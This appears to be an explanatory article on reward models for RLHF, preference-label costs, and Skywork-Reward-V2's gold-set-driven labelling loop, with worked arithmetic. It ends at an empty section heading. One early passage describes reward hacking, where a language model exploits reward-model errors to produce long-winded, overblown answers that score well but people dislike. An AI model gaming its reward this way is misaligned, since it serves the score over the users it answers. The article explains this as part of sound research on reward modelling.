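# Finding where a reward model fails with a trusted test set, and labelling similar examples

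## Reward models, preference labels and the cost of labelling

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how highly people would rate that answer. Developers of language models use these scores to decide which outputs to encourage, because nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is helpful or well put. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer someone judged better. Reliable labels are expensive and slow to collect, so developers have a limited supply. One way to make better use of a labelling budget is to test the reward model on a small set of trusted labels, find where it errs, and buy new labels for examples similar to the ones it got wrong.

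### What the scores are for

The main use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT's first release possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. RLHF relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. A label therefore records only which of two answers was preferred, and both may be wrong.

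In the third step the language model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, π for the language model in training and π_ref for its starting version. The algorithm then looks for the π that maximises

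average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-N selection uses the same scores but doesn't train the language model further. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the top score. This works with almost any language model.

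Both uses select for high scores, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Rare errors can therefore do more harm than their share of ordinary answers would suggest. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one answer in a hundred. A user who gets a single random answer sees an overrated one 1% of the time. With N = 64, the chance that at least one is among the candidates is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, and it is chosen if the overrating is large enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, notes that a larger N can make errors in the reward model easier to exploit. This is usually called reward hacking, and it typically produces repetitive, long-winded or stylistically overblown answers that score well but that people dislike.

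### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects the two. The standard rule comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength s and sets the probability that item i beats item j at s_i / (s_i + s_j). If each strength is written as e^r, so that the score r can take any value, the formula turns into

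p = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here y_w is the answer labelled as better (the winner), y_l is the other answer, and p is the probability the reward model assigns to the label.

If the winner in a pair scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that the winner is preferred is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Adding 10 to both scores leaves p unchanged because the formula uses only the difference, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. The training data also doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts, because each pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

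The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of the loss

L = −log p = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference is p − 1. Training on a pair therefore pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's with a strength of 1 − p, which is large when the model scores the rejected response higher and close to zero when it already scores the preferred response much higher.

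| Winner's score minus loser's score | p | Loss | Push on the scores (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column shows one reason the choice of pairs to label matters. Training on a pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin barely changes it, while training on one that it gets wrong changes it a good deal. The same arithmetic makes labelling mistakes harmful. If the model rightly assigns a probability of 0.98 to one answer and the annotator marks the other by accident, the push is 0.98 in the wrong direction.

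The usual test metric is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the labelled winner the higher score, or equivalently in which p exceeds 0.5. Guessing yields 50%. The model is more confident the further p lies from 0.5. For a labelled pair, p is the probability the model assigns to the label. An unlabelled pair has no known winner yet, so confidence means the larger of p and 1 − p.

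A reward model can have higher accuracy than another but a worse average loss. Suppose one model gives the labels of three pairs probabilities of 0.69, 0.95 and 0.40, and another gives all three 0.51. The second model's accuracy is 100%, against 67% for the first, but its average loss is 0.67, against 0.45, because it hardly distinguishes between the answers in each pair.

Accuracy also does not show where a reward model makes errors. Developers normally measure it on held-out pairs, which they keep out of training to test the model on unseen data. But Liu, Shi and Sun warn that good held-out accuracy does not guarantee a good language model after optimisation. Optimisation changes which answers the language model produces, and the new answers may be of a kind that was rare or absent among the test pairs.

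### Why good labels are scarce

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a leading language model costs less than a cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues report a similar gap in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They estimate $1.30 per human-labelled pair, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Their synthetic pairs, for which one language model writes the conversation and another labels it, cost one to two cents each. For the helpfulness task, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives an older estimate of about a tenfold gap, with human labels at $0.67 and model labels at $0.06.

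The human figure covers only annotators' pay. According to Lambert, a small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, and the data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early data while they and the annotators work out what the instructions mean. They also need to book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

Paying more for labels does not guarantee that annotators will agree. For *Human or Synthetic?*, two of the researchers independently labelled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons of helpful answers and 60% of the comparisons of summaries, while chance agreement would be 50%. With only 50 comparisons per task, these rates have margins of error of 11 to 14 percentage points, but they are not out of line with the 63% agreement the paper cites for an early and widely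 used set of helpfulness labels from Anthropic.

If every pair has one right label and each annotator independently finds it with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 63% then means q is about 0.75. Under these assumptions, about one label in four is wrong, and even a perfect reward model would match a single annotator's labels only about 75% of the time.

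The assumption is too harsh in one respect, since some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, values or expertise. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common refinement that multiplies the score difference by a reliability factor β for each annotator. In the pair with scores 1.2 and 0.4, an annotator with β = 2 would pick the higher-scoring answer 83% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 60%. This accounts for carelessness but doesn't settle whose preferences the reward model should predict when careful people differ, which the survey treats as an open question.

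Labels from language models avoid most of the cost but have a different weakness, which is that their errors are systematic. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines two of these biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. Asking twice with the order swapped exposes this bias and largely cancels it. Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer of two equally good answers, and swapping the order does not correct it. Language models also tend to rate their own answers above those of other models.

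Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than synthetic labels. Noise averages out over many labels but bias does not, so a hundred thousand labels from a judge that favours length will train the reward model to favour length. Human annotators still lean towards flattery and length, and the opening words of an answer sway them more than they should.

Repeating the question cannot correct this kind of bias. Banerjee and colleagues asked their labelling model for 32 judgements on every pair, in random order, and took the majority. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness matched the majority, so the label was stable, but a person might still have chosen differently.

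In their main experiment, they trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic pairs at equal cost. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they trained on both, but most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or fell. Results with human data improved slowly and became competitive only at $13,000. At that budget, they beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but they never beat it on summaries.

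Two features of the design limit how far this result applies to reward models. The experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A language model also judged the final answers, and it may have shared some biases with the model that labelled the synthetic data. Still, one would expect an early plateau if cheap labels were limited by the model that produced them, and the result suggests that past some point more labels of the same kind add little.

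Mixing the two sources of training labels did not help much either. Splitting a $13,000 budget between them nearly always gave a worse result than using the better source alone. A few hundred careful human labels may be more useful for testing the reward model, to find the errors that remain after training on cheap labels.

### Letting the model influence what gets labelled

A developer who can't afford to label every pair can choose pairs at random or use the current model to help choose them, which is called active learning. A classic source is Lewis and Gale's *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994), which aimed to sort news stories into categories so rare that random sampling hardly ever found a member. If one story in a thousand belongs to the category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. Their procedure, uncertainty sampling, starts with a rough classifier,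 applies it to all unlabelled stories, asks a person to label the few whose estimated probability of belonging to the category is closest to 0.5, retrains, and repeats. On some 319,000 Associated Press headlines, with four new labels per round, it reduced the number of labels needed for a given quality by a factor of up to 500. Much of that saving came from the rarity of the categories, which ranged from 0.07% to 0.5% of the headlines. Preference pairs have no such rare class to search for, so the figure can't be used to predict the saving for reward models.

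Lewis and Gale also noted that their method resembles an older one, which trains on examples the classifier gets wrong. Without labels, a developer can only estimate which examples those are. The classifier's uncertainty is a reasonable guide, but it misses cases where the classifier is confident and wrong. With a small set of trusted labels, the developer can see the reward model's mistakes on those pairs directly, but still has to test whether it makes the same mistakes on similar pairs elsewhere.

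The approach needs three sets of data, named here as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the fullest published example. The gold set contains preference pairs with carefully verified human labels, used to test the reward model. The silver set contains pairs with cheaper labels, usually produced by language models, used to train it. The unverified pool contains the many remaining pairs, which have either no label or one that nobody has checked.

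The developer first tests the current reward model on the gold set. If the model gets several similar pairs wrong, they may point to a failure region, a describable group of inputs on which it errs more often than it does overall. The developer then searches the unverified pool for pairs that resemble the errors. Language models or people label these pairs, and the new labels join the silver data. Finally, the developer retrains the reward model on the enlarged silver data and repeats the process.

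## The labelling loop, step by step, in Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork AI released Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in July 2025. Liu and colleagues trained the models on pairs from SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million existing preference pairs, after deciding which of its labels to keep. A version of their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

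The pipeline has two stages. In Stage 1, the team ran the labelling loop eight times, on fewer than a million pairs in total. In Stage 2, they used the resulting reward models to filter the remaining tens of millions of pairs, with no further human labelling.

### The pool and the seed data

The 40 million pairs come from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models, and over 95% are in English. Requests for information and coding questions make up 73%. Liu and colleagues first tried to generate new answers to the prompts, but they could not afford to do this at scale, so they kept the original answers.

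Every pair in the unverified pool therefore already has a label, which may be wrong. The team labels each pair again. If the new label matches the old one, the pair joins the training data. If it doesn't, the team leaves the pair out or, in some versions of the data, swaps the preferred and rejected answers.

Before each iteration, the team removes duplicates and any pair that shares 13 consecutive words with a prompt from the benchmarks they later use for evaluation. Otherwise, the loop could retrieve the test questions.

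The loop also needs some labels to start from, so the team took a seed of 80,000 preference pairs from the company's previous reward models. According to the page for that project, *Skywork Reward*, its developers had already removed 4,957 pairs because they overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. Human annotators verified one part of the seed, which became the first gold set, and language models verified another part, which became the first silver set.

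### Five attributes for each pair

Language models read each pair and write five attributes for it. The last column of the table gives example attributes for an invented pair, in which a user asks why a Python function returns nothing and gets two answers.

| Attribute | What it records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Task category | The kind of request | Coding and debugging |
| Objectivity | Whether the better answer is a matter of fact or of taste | Objective |
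| Controversiality | How much people are likely to disagree | Low |
| Desired attributes | Qualities the user would want in an answer | Finds the actual bug, explains it briefly |
| Annotation guideline | How to decide between these two answers | Prefer the answer whose corrected code returns the right value |

The first three attributes help the team spread its labelling over different kinds of request. Annotators use the other two to decide what to look for in each pair. They therefore judge pairs using criteria that a language model wrote, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. The search for similar pairs also uses all five attributes.

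The team had people check a random sample of 500 to see how reliable the attributes are. The checkers accepted the task category in 96% of cases, the controversiality level in 91% and the objectivity label in 87%. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the desired attributes an average of 4.5 and the guidelines 4.0. About one objectivity label in eight is wrong, which matters because annotators give priority to pairs marked as objective and uncontroversial. Some objective pairs therefore get lower priority than they should, and some subjective pairs get higher priority.

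Annotators see the conversation, both answers and the attributes. They may consult search engines and language models but must make the decision themselves. This protocol made the labels more useful for training. For objective pairs, language models check each answer for correctness in advance to save time, but the annotator still reads both answers. If an annotator can't tell which answer is better, the team drops the pair instead of passing it to a language model.

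### Training on silver labels and testing on gold ones

In each iteration, the team first trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver set, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Later checkpoints are not always better, so the team tests each one on the gold set and keeps the one that gets the most pairs right.

For each gold pair, the team then records p, the surviving model's probability for the human label. In the invented Python example, suppose the annotator preferred the answer that finds the bug, but the reward model mistakenly gives a higher score to a longer answer that misses it, and p is 0.3.

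In this step the team uses the gold pairs to choose which checkpoint to keep and which new pairs to look for, but does not train the reward model on them. After each iteration the team also tests the model on a separate set of human labels as a sanity check, though no decision in the pipeline depends on the result.

### The first retrieval: new pairs that resemble the gold pairs

To find similar pairs in the pool, Liu and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embed the conversation together with the five attributes and retrieve the pairs whose embeddings are closest. They don't embed the two answers, which therefore affect the search only through the attributes that describe them. For the Python pair, the search would probably return other debugging questions with similar guidelines, whether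 or not one of their answers is long and wrong.

The number of neighbours that each gold pair brings in, k, depends on p:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5,

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to the next whole number. The Python pair, with p = 0.3, brings in eight new pairs. A gold pair that the model gets right with p = 0.51 brings in four, since 8 × 0.49 is 3.92. One with p = 0.9 brings in one, since 8 × 0.1 is 0.8.

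The rule brings in eight neighbours for every gold pair the model gets wrong, whether the error is narrow (p = 0.49) or confident (p = 0.02). For correct pairs, the number falls in steps as p rises, from four just above 0.5 to three at 0.625, two at 0.75 and one from 0.875 upwards. It never reaches zero, because the rule rounds fractions up.

The paper describes the method as retrieving examples similar to pairs that the model misclassifies or is unsure about, so this last detail is easy to miss. Under the formula, even a gold pair with p = 0.999 brings in a neighbour. One such pair makes little difference, but a good reward model gets most gold pairs right, so the neighbours of those pairs can together outnumber the neighbours of the pairs it gets wrong.

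This example assumes a gold set of 1,000 pairs, with p equal to 0.9 for every pair the model gets right. At 75% accuracy, the loop retrieves 2,000 neighbours for the 250 errors and 750 for the 750 correct pairs, so errors account for about 73% of the retrievals. At 95% accuracy, it retrieves 400 neighbours for the 50 errors and 950 for the 950 correct pairs, so errors account for about 30%.

| Accuracy on 1,000 gold pairs | Retrievals from errors | Retrievals from correct pairs | Share from errors |
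|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,000 | 750 | 73% |
| 85% | 1,200 | 850 | 59% |
| 95% | 400 | 950 | 30% |

These numbers count retrievals before duplicates are removed. Different gold pairs can have the same neighbours, and if the pairs the model gets wrong cluster around similar prompts, their neighbours will overlap more than those of the pairs it gets right.

Assuming that p is 0.9 gives each correct pair the smallest possible k, which raises the errors' share of retrievals. A model with 75% accuracy is likely to have lower confidence on many of the pairs it gets right. If every correct pair brought in two neighbours, the errors' share would be 57% instead of 73%. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits, and even at those limits, errors account for less than half of the retrievals once accuracy passes about 89%.

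As the reward model improves, the method shifts from targeted towards broad sampling. Some targeting remains, since at 95% accuracy the errors make up 5% of the gold pairs but account for up to 30% of the retrievals. But by then most new labels go to pairs similar to those the model already gets right. These labels may still be useful, for instance to keep the model from getting worse on prompts it now handles well, but they don't follow from the idea of labelling where the model fails.

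This broad sampling also differs from drawing pairs at random from the pool. It retrieves the neighbours of each gold pair, so the retrieved pairs reflect the mix of topics in the gold set. A kind of request that is common in the pool but missing from the gold set will rarely be retrieved, regardless of how well the reward model handles it.

### The second retrieval: gold pairs as worked examples

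Human annotators then label a small share of the retrieved pairs, which go into the gold set, so it grows with each iteration. Language models label most of the pairs, and those go into the silver set.

A second search runs in the opposite direction. For each pair that needs a label, the team looks up similar pairs in the gold set and adds at most eight of them to the language model's prompt as examples, along with their attributes and human labels. The model also gets the human annotators' guidelines, without the passages about consulting language models and, if it can't browse, without those about searching the web.

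| | First retrieval | Second retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A gold pair, with k depending on p | A pair that needs a label |
| Searches | The unverified pool | The gold set |
| Finds | New pairs to label | Worked examples for the labelling model |
| Upper limit | 8 per gold pair | 8 per prompt |

To guard against the biases of individual models, the team calls the answers "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2" and shuffles their order, which counters position bias. It also asks each model several times, takes the most common verdict, and then combines the verdicts of different models. It asks for comparisons instead of scores because it would be hard to get people and language models to use the same scale.

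In the Python example, the reward model's mistake leads the loop to retrieve eight similar debugging questions. When a language model labels one of them, the original Python pair may well be among its worked examples, since the two are close in the embedding space. That pair would show the language model that a person preferred the short answer that found the bug. If the language model applies the same standard, the silver set gains several pairs that train the reward model against its mistake.

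The same process can also spread a wrong gold label. If the annotator picked the wrong answer to the Python question, a reward model that gets it right will appear to have made an error. The loop will then retrieve eight neighbours of that pair and may show the labelling models the wrong verdict as an example to follow. How often this happens depends on the accuracy of the gold labels and on how strongly a single example influences the labelling models.

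Retraining on the enlarged silver set then starts the next iteration. The labelling models changed during the project. At first they included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Later the team added models with web search, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and replaced the weaker open models with larger ones. If a late iteration improved the reward model, the improvement may be partly due to better labellers rather than the choice of pairs.

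### Stage 2: filtering tens of millions of pairs

Even language-model labels become expensive when a team needs tens of millions of them. Scoring a pair with a reward model costs much less, so Stage 2 uses reward models to decide which remaining pairs to examine more closely.

The first filter uses the best reward model from Stage 1. If it gives the existing winner the higher score, so that p is above 0.5, the pair keeps its label. Otherwise, the team uses language models to relabel the pair, again with similar gold pairs as worked examples. The filter ignores the reward model's confidence, so a pair with p = 0.51 passes just as one with p = 0.99 does.

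For the second filter, Liu and colleagues train another reward model, called the gold reward model, using only the human-verified pairs collected so far. It is meant to approximate how human annotators would label pairs they never saw. The team keeps a pair if its existing label agrees with the gold reward model and also with either the best Stage 1 reward model or the language models.

In the appendix, the filter instead keeps pairs on which both reward models agree with the existing label and flips pairs "where there is disagreement". The two descriptions give different results when the gold reward model and the language models accept a label that the best reward model rejects.

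| Gold reward model | Best Stage 1 reward model | Language models | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the label | Accepts | Either | Keep | Keep |
| Accepts | Rejects | Accept | Keep | Don't keep |
| Accepts | Rejects | Reject | Don't keep | Don't keep |
| Rejects | Either | Either | Don't keep | Don't keep |

Anyone reproducing Stage 2 would have to choose between these rules. The choice affects the pairs on which the two reward models differ, which probably include many of the difficult cases.

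About 5 million pairs passed the second filter without new attributes or labels. The finished collection contains 26 million curated pairs, at most about a million of which came from the seed and Stage 1. The remaining 20 million or so came through Stage 2 in some other way, either because they were labelled using language models or because their existing labels already matched the best reward model's ranking. The split between these two groups affects the cost, since labelling a pair with language models is far more expensive than checking its label against a reward model.

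The filters reject the other 14 million pairs. The team tried to reuse them by swapping the winner and loser, reasoning that a rejected label is probably the wrong way round. One of the eight models, an experimental 8-billion-parameter version, was trained on flipped pairs in addition to the 26 million. People who checked samples of the kept and flipped pairs mostly agreed with the filters. But Liu and colleagues caution that not every discarded pair has a wrong label, and they did not have the budget to check the flipped pairs thoroughly.

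Agreement between the judges in Stage 2 is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all depend on the gold set. The gold reward model is trained on it, the language models are given examples from it, and the best Stage 1 reward model was trained on labels influenced by those examples. If the annotators shared a bias, all three could reproduce it.

### What the human labels cost, and how many there were

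Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labelling, including some of the paper's authors, who were unpaid. Each preference pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label. Together the annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

This is less than the dollar or more that Lambert says a human preference label usually costs. The authors' unpaid work and advance checks by language models may explain part of the difference. A developer who hires outside annotators and has no free labour will probably pay more.

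Nine months are about 39 weeks, so the weekly output implies a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels. At the stated cost per pair, these would have cost about $8,000 to $82,000. The paper also says that "fewer than 500K pairs" went through full human verification in Stage 1, which is compatible with this estimate but suggests a much larger gold set. To verify nearly 500,000 pairs in nine months, the annotators would have needed to label almost 13,000 a week, more than four times the highest output reported.

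Other remarks in the paper support different estimates. Liu and colleagues put the human contribution at a couple of per cent of the final training pool. Two per cent of 26 million is 520,000, while 100,000 would be 0.4%. But they also advise other developers that gold pairs on the order of 100,000 are enough to train strong reward models, which fits the lower estimate better.

The retrieval rule gives another rough check on the size of the gold set. Each gold pair retrieves at least one neighbour per iteration, even if the reward model makes no errors. If the gold set had grown steadily from nothing to 400,000 pairs over eight iterations, it would have averaged 200,000 pairs and retrieved at least 1.6 million neighbours in total, but Stage 1 used fewer than a million pairs. This makes a smaller gold set more plausible but doesn't rule out a large one, because duplicates could account for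 the gap.

None of these figures establishes the size of the gold set. Counts for each iteration, taken from the data or the pipeline code, would give the size. Readers asked for the data and the code on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Liu and colleagues.

The plan in the paper's budgeting example exceeds its budget. The example assumes that a developer has $50,000, with illustrative prices of $0.50 for a gold label, $0.05 for a silver label and $0.01 for a pair in Stage 2. Spending everything on gold labels would buy 100,000 of them. The proposed alternative is to spend $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 silver labels and several million pairs in Stage 2. But the silver labels alone would cost $25,000, which leaves nothing for Stage 2. A plan that does fit would be 50,000 gold labels for $25,000, 200,000 silver labels for $10,000 and 1.5 million pairs in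 Stage 2 for $15,000.

Even the lowest of these estimates is for a much larger project than one with a few hundred gold labels. With 300 gold pairs and 75% accuracy, the same retrieval rule would add between 825 and 1,500 new pairs per iteration before duplicates are removed, depending on how confident the model is on the pairs it gets right. All of the new pairs would be neighbours of those 300, and 600 of them would be retrieved using only the 75 pairs the model gets wrong.

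## The gold set and how much it can show

A gold set needs verified labels, which someone has checked more carefully than ordinary annotations. It must be held out, meaning the reward model under test has not trained on it. It must also be representative, meaning its prompts and answers resemble those the model will score in use.

Each condition can fail on its own. Suppose a company builds a reward model for a coding assistant. If the company sets aside 300 pairs from real use but labels them in a hurry, wrong labels can count the model's correct judgments as errors. If specialists label the 300 pairs carefully but copies end up in the training data, the model can score well by memorizing them. If the specialists instead label 300 textbook exercises that are not in the training data, the score is accurate for textbook exercises but may not hold for the long, vague requests that users send.

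### Benchmarks, training data and "gold reward models"

A public benchmark can have excellent labels and still not work as a developer's gold set, because the developer's own users will send a different mix of prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. The final score is an unweighted average over the domains, so 102 questions with several correct answers count as much as 475 tests of factual accuracy.

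Publication also makes it harder to know whether a benchmark is still held out. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in public test sets and found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, against 38% for comparable reward models. They suggest that the test data may have leaked into its training data or its developers may have optimised too closely for these benchmarks, but they can't tell which. Liu and colleagues searched for leaks a second time, matching sequences as short as five words in prompts and answers, and found none.

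A third possible explanation is that a reward model agrees with these labels because it is unusually good at ignoring style, which would be a legitimate reason. By Land and Bikel's counts, about 71% of the suspect items in preference benchmarks come from RM-Bench, which tests this ability.

The same expert labels can be a gold set for one model and training data for another, because a set is only held out from a particular model. For example, Skywork's gold pairs can test the reward models trained on silver labels, but not the gold reward model from Stage 2, which was trained on those pairs.

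In simulation studies, "gold reward model" has another meaning, which is a model that stands in for human experts. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing pairs to label. To avoid paying people for every comparison, Yang and colleagues used an existing reward model, PairRM, both to label the pairs and to judge the results. This gives unlimited, consistent labels, but the results measure agreement with PairRM, which they acknowledge is not the real ground truth.

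### How annotators make a trusted label

Skywork's annotators follow written guidelines that differ by task category, objectivity and controversiality. They must use a search engine to check facts, and they have a language model run code to see whether it works. They also correct the machine-written attributes of each gold pair.

The right check depends on the kind of question. In *RewardBench 2*, a program tests whether an answer obeys an instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, and the researchers then confirm that obeying it hasn't spoiled the answer. For mathematics, they take the most common answer as a candidate and check every item by hand. For factual accuracy, two language models judge each answer independently, and the researchers keep it only if the two agree. People only spot-check the factual answers, so an error that both models make can end up in the test set.

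Discussion can settle some disagreements. The annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test set of long research reports, first ranked the reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed the conflicting cases, agreement rose to about 85%. Some of that rise may come from one annotator learning of facts they had missed, and some from one annotator giving way to another. The final figure doesn't show how much each contributed, so the independent labels are worth keeping.

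Skywork's annotators drop undecidable pairs, including those where the user asks something vague and both answers ask for clarification in slightly different words. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports removing 38% of its samples, 23% because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific and 15% because the annotators could not agree. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, instead merges answers with conflicting judgements and treats them as similar in quality.

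Liu and colleagues measured how much the extra care improves a reward model. The same annotators labelled three subsets of pairs under three sets of conditions. The researchers then used each set of labels to improve the same seed reward model and averaged its scores over several benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (seed model) | 71.0 | – |
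| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the five attributes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on each subset and found that the results differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from bare labelling is therefore too small to distinguish from a difference between subsets. The attributes beat bare labelling by 0.7 points, which is barely more than that difference. The full protocol beats bare labelling by 2.8 points, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of subset.

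The experiment tests how useful the labels are for training, which is only indirect evidence that they are correct. It also doesn't separate the effects of the search engine and the language models. Liu and colleagues note that most preference benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels. Consulting language models may bring annotators' judgments closer to the benchmark labels as well as closer to the truth.

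### The price of choosing clear-cut pairs

Skywork's annotators first label the objective, uncontroversial pairs, which are quicker to check and easier to label correctly. Such pairs are also common, since about 75% of the pairs are objective and 74% have low controversiality. But labelling them first leaves the gold set with the fewest examples of the questions people disagree on most.

Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of objective pairs and 70% of subjective ones. If a quarter of the pairs it judges in use are subjective, its overall accuracy there is 85%. On a gold set with only 5% subjective pairs, its accuracy would be 89%. If that set had 300 pairs, 15 would be subjective, and the accuracy on those 15 would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. With 75 subjective pairs, the margin would be about 10 points.

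Some evidence suggests that reward models do worse on these questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares reward models' and language models' ratings of answers to open-ended questions with human ratings. The correlation is weaker where annotators disagree and where people rate the answers as similar in quality. Part of the drop is expected, because similar ratings leave little variation for a model to match, but the result is still a reason to test these cases separately.

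### When the gold label is disputed or wrong

Annotators may disagree about a label because some made mistakes or because their judgements really differ, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats these two causes separately. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. A majority vote produces the same kind of label in all these cases. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that how developers combine conflicting judgements determines which of them the reward model can learn from.

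Gold labels also depend on who the annotators are. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each labelled. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items. Jha then kept only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers and experts still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these items.

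This doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If every annotator independently finds the right answer with probability q, two unanimous pairs of annotators contradict each other with probability

2q²(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)².

This comes to 9.2% when q is about 0.82, so four equally skilled people who are each wrong 18% of the time would produce the same result. The figure still shows that agreement between two annotators is weak evidence that a label is correct.

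Averages can hide the problem. In Jha's data, the six language models ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels, because many of the reversals cancelled out. A labelling loop uses each gold pair separately, so the reversals don't cancel. Jha expects this to cause trouble for methods that use labels to choose what to annotate next, but did not test it. He recommends reporting who the annotators were and keeping each person's label.

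Land and Bikel audited finished test sets for errors. They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models. For most items, they fitted two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the label. In one curve, the strongest models always match the label, and in the other they never do. They flagged an item for review if the second curve fitted its results better.

About 5% of all items were on the list, but the share varied widely. It was 32% in RM-Bench's hard chat subset and 21% in *RewardBench 2*'s instruction-following domain, compared with 1% to 3% in RM-Bench's mathematics subsets. Some answers are labelled better because they obey a rule, even though the label ignores what the user wanted. Other labels repeat mistakes from older datasets. In one case, the answer labelled better on a question about business etiquette in Japan claims that women are expected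 to lead meetings.

According to the reference labels in the audit, 81% of the listed items are mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But those labels come from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a bias, the method can flag correct labels as errors. This is a particular concern for RM-Bench, where a short correct answer is often paired with a longer one that contains a planted mistake.

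An earlier check was more reassuring. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports 98% agreement when three doctoral students relabelled each of 50 RewardBench items that the best models most often got wrong. The two results are compatible, because with 50 items the true rate could be as low as 90%, and most of the items on Land and Bikel's list come from other benchmarks.

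Training can cope with a fair number of bad labels. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers had to swap 16% of the training labels for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one, to halve the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers. A gold set has less tolerance for mistakes. If a reward model has true accuracy a and a share e of the gold labels is wrong, independently of the model's own errors, its measured accuracy is

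a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The table assumes that 5% of the gold labels are wrong.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors caused by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.5% | 14% |
| 85% | 81.5% | 23% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |

The more accurate the reward model, the larger the share of its apparent errors that are pairs it judged correctly. At 95% accuracy, that share is half. A developer should have someone recheck each apparent error before using it to choose new examples to label.

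### What a small gold set can rule out

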